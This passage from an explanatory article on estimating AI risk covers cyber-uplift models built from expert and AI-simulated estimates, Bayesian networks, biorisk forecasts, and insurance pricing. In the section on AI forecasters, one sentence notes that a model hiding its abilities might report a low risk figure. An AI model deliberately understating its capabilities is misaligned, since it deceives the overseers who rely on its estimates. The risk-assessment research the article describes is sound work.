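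The same figures show how a risk threshold could set a capability threshold. If a regulator allowed AI to add no more than 50 million dollars of risk a year, and the other figures stayed the same, AI would exceed the limit once attackers' chance of breaking in passed about 19 per cent. The company would then look for the test result at which experts expect AI to give attackers that chance.

### From test scores to probabilities

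Finding that test result is the hardest part of the method. Murray and colleagues used two sets of tests, each with 40 tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each set. They then asked experts what would happen to each factor if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

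The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, each expert had to make 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. This process takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers told an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different imaginary experts. A human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

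A simulation combined the estimates. In each run it picked one expert and drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, which preserved any general optimism or pessimism the expert had.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models available in October 2025 increased the expected harm. The estimates for the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, fell below the baseline, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder the attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, a fault in the method that lowered the average by cutting off the rare, very expensive outcomes.

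The researchers compared human and simulated experts on the small-business scenario. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6 per cent on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' answers were up to 70 per cent lower. After the simulation multiplied the estimates together, the humans' figure for the increase in risk was much larger than the simulated experts', in some cases more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a figure with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks.

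Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements, for example over how many criminals would take up ransomware if it became easier.

### Bayesian networks

A chain of steps can't easily show how one cause affects several parts of an attack, or how an estimate should change when new evidence arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks for this. Each node is an uncertain quantity, such as how convincing AI-written emails are, and arrows show which quantities influence which others. SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks.

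Suppose analysts see a 30 per cent chance that criminals have an AI tool that writes scam emails as well as an expert. If they have it, there is a 50 per cent chance that yearly losses will pass an agreed limit, and otherwise a 10 per cent chance:

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22 per cent

Then the number of reported scam emails doubles. The analysts had thought this 80 per cent likely if the tool exists and 20 per cent likely if it doesn't. The chance that it exists is now

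0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63 per cent

and the chance of passing the limit rises to about 35 per cent, assuming the reports matter only as evidence about the tool. A company could monitor this figure and act before it got too high, while a capability threshold shows only whether the model has crossed the line.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues use email scams as their case study because there is some evidence to put into the network. In one experiment, 54 per cent of recipients clicked on links in messages from a fully automated AI system, the same rate as for messages from human experts. The rate for ordinary scam messages was 12 per cent. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as five years earlier. AI may have caused only a small part of that increase, and the network would have to separate its effect from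 everything else.

The networks have practical limits. A node with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Much of the data comes from security companies, which may exaggerate threats to sell their products. A network also can't show how much risk is too much. The researchers suggest that its final node could have states such as "low", "high" and "intolerable", but somebody would still have to define these words.

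The researchers also found that some AI companies already used numbers in their cyber thresholds, though not probabilities. The developer Magic set its limit at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework would have rated a model high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations. OpenAI later dropped this figure, and the researchers don't know why.

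### What 22 experts left unsolved

Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance for their paper, published in September 2026. The experts did not agree on a best method, and the paper is mostly a list of open questions.

The most serious problem is how to check a model of a catastrophe that has never happened. An insurer can compare a flood model with past floods. The participants suggested testing parts of an AI risk model instead, for example with experiments that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Modellers can also vary each input to see how much the result depends on it. This shows where better data would help most, but a model whose results barely change can still be wrong.

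Even the baseline without AI is getting harder to estimate. As criminals use AI in ways that outsiders can't see, nobody will be able to observe what attacks look like without it. In the ransomware example, the "without AI" column would become guesswork, and so would the uplift calculated from it.

Most current models also treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI system that is good at one is probably good at the others. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a new AI system is equally likely to be skilled, with a 60 per cent chance of success at each step, or unskilled, with a 10 per cent chance. The average for each step is 35 per cent, and multiplying the three averages gives 4.3 per cent. But the true chance that the attack succeeds is the average of 0.6³ and 0.1³, which is 10.9 per cent. SaferAI reduces this problem by tying its estimates to the same test scores. Giving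 each step to a separate assessor, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, could make it worse unless all the assessors assume the same level of skill.

Modelling these connections takes a lot of work, since five inputs have ten possible pairs and ten inputs have 45. The participants doubted that more detail was worth adding when the data were so poor.

They also noted that any set of scenarios covers only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so the total risk estimate is likely to be too low. This underestimate matters little for choosing between safeguards. But a company can't show that its total cyber risk is below a limit by estimating the risk from nine types of cyberattack, because a type it left out might be the worst.

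The participants expected the field to need several models, and thought it could matter more for the models to agree on which safeguard works best than on the total risk. Similarly, nuclear plants made more use of the weaknesses listed in their fault trees than of the overall odds of a meltdown. If the participants are right, AI risk models will be useful to companies well before they can support a risk threshold.

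Some of the open questions are about institutions. Participants thought no organisation should both advise a developer and audit its model. They also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before they have fixed it, because without it a company has good reason to keep quiet.

### The chance of a human-caused epidemic

Biology has much less data than computer crime, so researchers have gone directly to expert opinion. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters. They asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how this likelihood would change if AI models reached certain abilities.

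The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 per cent a year, or about once in 330 years. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent, or once in 67 years, if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, reports similar results for the general forecasters.

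These numbers are very high by the standards of other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for the transport of dangerous substances, where safety officials consider a yearly risk of one in 10,000 unacceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is 120 times that limit. The comparison is imperfect, because the forecast covers the whole world and every company's AI models, while the British limit covers one activity in one country. But even one-hundredth of the increase would exceed the limit. A regulator who believed these experts and applied ordinary industrial standards would have to demand very strong safeguards.

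The experts thought that safeguards could work. In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, which raised their median forecast to 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The forecast assumes that governments could stop companies from publishing the weights of their leading models, which may be the hardest part.

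Asking experts what would happen if AI reached a certain ability can also produce misleading estimates. An expert may raise the estimate because they assume that AI would then be advancing quickly in every field. A company that used this estimate to set a threshold for the ability would attribute too much of the increase to that ability alone.

The medians also don't show how much people disagree. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, put nearly the same question to 77 forecasters and experts in a later survey. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of respondents answered 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter answered 1 per cent or more. The middle half of the answers therefore differed by a factor of up to 200. If the limit were one in 1,000, the median respondent would put the risk already above it, while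 at least a quarter would put the risk at a twentieth of the limit or less.

### How good the forecasts have been

The epidemic forecasts depend on judgements about how quickly AI will improve and how much a given improvement will help someone do harm. People can check both kinds of judgement, though they can't yet check the forecasts themselves.

Most of the biology experts in the 2025 study thought that AI would not match top virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the non-profit SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025. The condition expected to raise the risk fivefold had therefore been met before the study was published.

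Forecasts of AI progress in other fields were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 per cent, and the actual result was 40.7. For a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. The clearest miss was on Cybench, one of the two tests on which SaferAI's cyber models depend, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low.

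Forecasts that underestimate how fast AI will improve affect SaferAI's models less than one might expect, because the models estimate the risk at each test score and don't need to predict when AI will reach it. But once AI can solve the hardest task in the test, further improvements don't change the models' risk estimates, even though they may greatly increase the harm to victims.

Forecasters have erred in the opposite direction on the second kind of judgement. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had AI models from mid-2025, some of which had no biological safeguards. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

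| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| General forecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI didn't measurably help, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, made the worst predictions. But the trial was small, and the percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. If AI had raised the success rate to 10 per cent, a group of this size would still have had four or fewer successes about one time in ten. The result rules out the large effect that forecasters expected from those models, but not a modest one, and today's models are far more capable.

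After seeing the trial result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their epidemic forecast, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The answers also moved closer together, but this may partly reflect people following the group, since they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result. Respondents now expected only 11 per cent of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2030, which may again underestimate progress.

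A risk estimate requires judging what a model does today and what people will do with it. A company can measure the first but has to guess at the second, so it should keep the two judgements separate. Their errors may partly cancel out, but nobody can count on that.

### Cheaper estimates from AI forecasters

AI systems may soon make much of this guessing cheaper. According to Jackson and colleagues, they may already match or beat people on some forecasting tasks. Some workshop participants had doubts about using AI in place of experts, but interest in testing it was strong because few people understand both AI and a field such as virology, and their time is expensive.

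If AI forecasters prove reliable, it will be harder to object that risk models take too much work. SaferAI needed months of work from nine specialists to cover one scenario, whereas an AI system could make thousands of estimates and repeat them whenever a new model came out. An AI company that still published no numbers could less easily blame a shortage of experts.

Jackson and colleagues point out that ForecastBench, a test that compares people and AI systems as forecasters, does not yet include the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. Doing well on other questions is weaker evidence of skill at estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The workshop participants also worried about circularity, since the AI making the estimate may be the same kind as the AI it is assessing. A model trying to hide its abilities would have a reason to give a low figure. Policymakers might also be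 slower to trust a number from an AI system than the same number from a panel of professors.

### What insurers exclude and cover

An insurer that doubts its estimate of a risk can refuse to cover it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusion.

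Insurers worried more about thousands of small claims at once than about one large claim. If many companies use the same AI model and an update makes it give bad advice, they could all claim in the same week. Cyber insurers have the same problem when many of their clients share a cloud provider.

Specialist policies cover narrower failures. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering businesses cover from insurers at Lloyd's of London against AI tools that perform badly. A policy might pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 per cent when the policy began to 85 per cent and this caused a loss. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018.

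Insurers can price this kind of cover in the ordinary way because they can test the product. If an insurer expects 4 in 100 similar chatbots to deteriorate this much in a year, it can learn from a few hundred customers within that year whether the figure was roughly right.

Cover for the AI labs themselves is harder to price. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to 300 million dollars of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even 300 million dollars is less than a third of the property damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's law. A lab can also lose more than that without a catastrophe. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors 1.5 billion dollars, five times as much, in a copyright case.

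A policy's price, unlike its size, can show how likely the insurer thinks a claim is. An insurer that charged $6 million a year for $300 million of cover and expected a profit would have to believe that the yearly chance of paying the full amount was below 2 per cent. A lab that published its premium and the terms of its cover would therefore give outsiders a rough upper limit on that chance, as judged by an insurer with money at stake. The limit would apply only to the kinds of harm the policy covers.

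The law professor Gabriel Weil would require AI developers to buy liability insurance. He argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that a developer that picks its own safety auditor creates a conflict of interest, while an insurer puts its own capital behind its assessment. The insurer would therefore have a strong reason to estimate the risk accurately, but only up to the policy limit. An insurer that will pay no more than $1 billion loses the same amount in a disaster that costs $1 billion as in one that costs $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to study the difference. Competition could also push premiums too low, as it has at times in cyber insurance.

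### Pricing hypothetical disasters

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, which would produce figures without making anyone buy a policy. The government has done this for years with hypothetical terrorist attacks through the Treasury's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which it shares the cost of very large attacks.

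Officials would describe an event in detail, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down the country's largest payroll company for a week. Each insurer would go through its policies and report what it would have to pay. Insurers know which businesses they cover and for how much, so they can estimate these losses better than an AI lab or a regulator could. The answers would also show whether a few insurers would bear most of the loss.

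This exercise estimates how much a disaster would cost, not how likely it is. If insurers reported a total of 20 billion dollars, the expected yearly loss would be 20 million dollars at a yearly chance of one in 1,000 and 400 million at one in 50. Somebody would still have to choose a probability, using the methods described above and facing the same disagreements. But a well-founded figure for severity would leave only the probability uncertain, and officials could collect that figure now.

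Because of the new exclusions, officials running the exercise would need to ask for the total damage as well as the insured part. An insurer whose policies exclude AI could truthfully report that the payroll attack would cost it nothing, even though the businesses and their unpaid workers would lose just as much. If officials asked only about insured losses, the reported cost of an AI disaster would fall each time another insurer stopped covering it.
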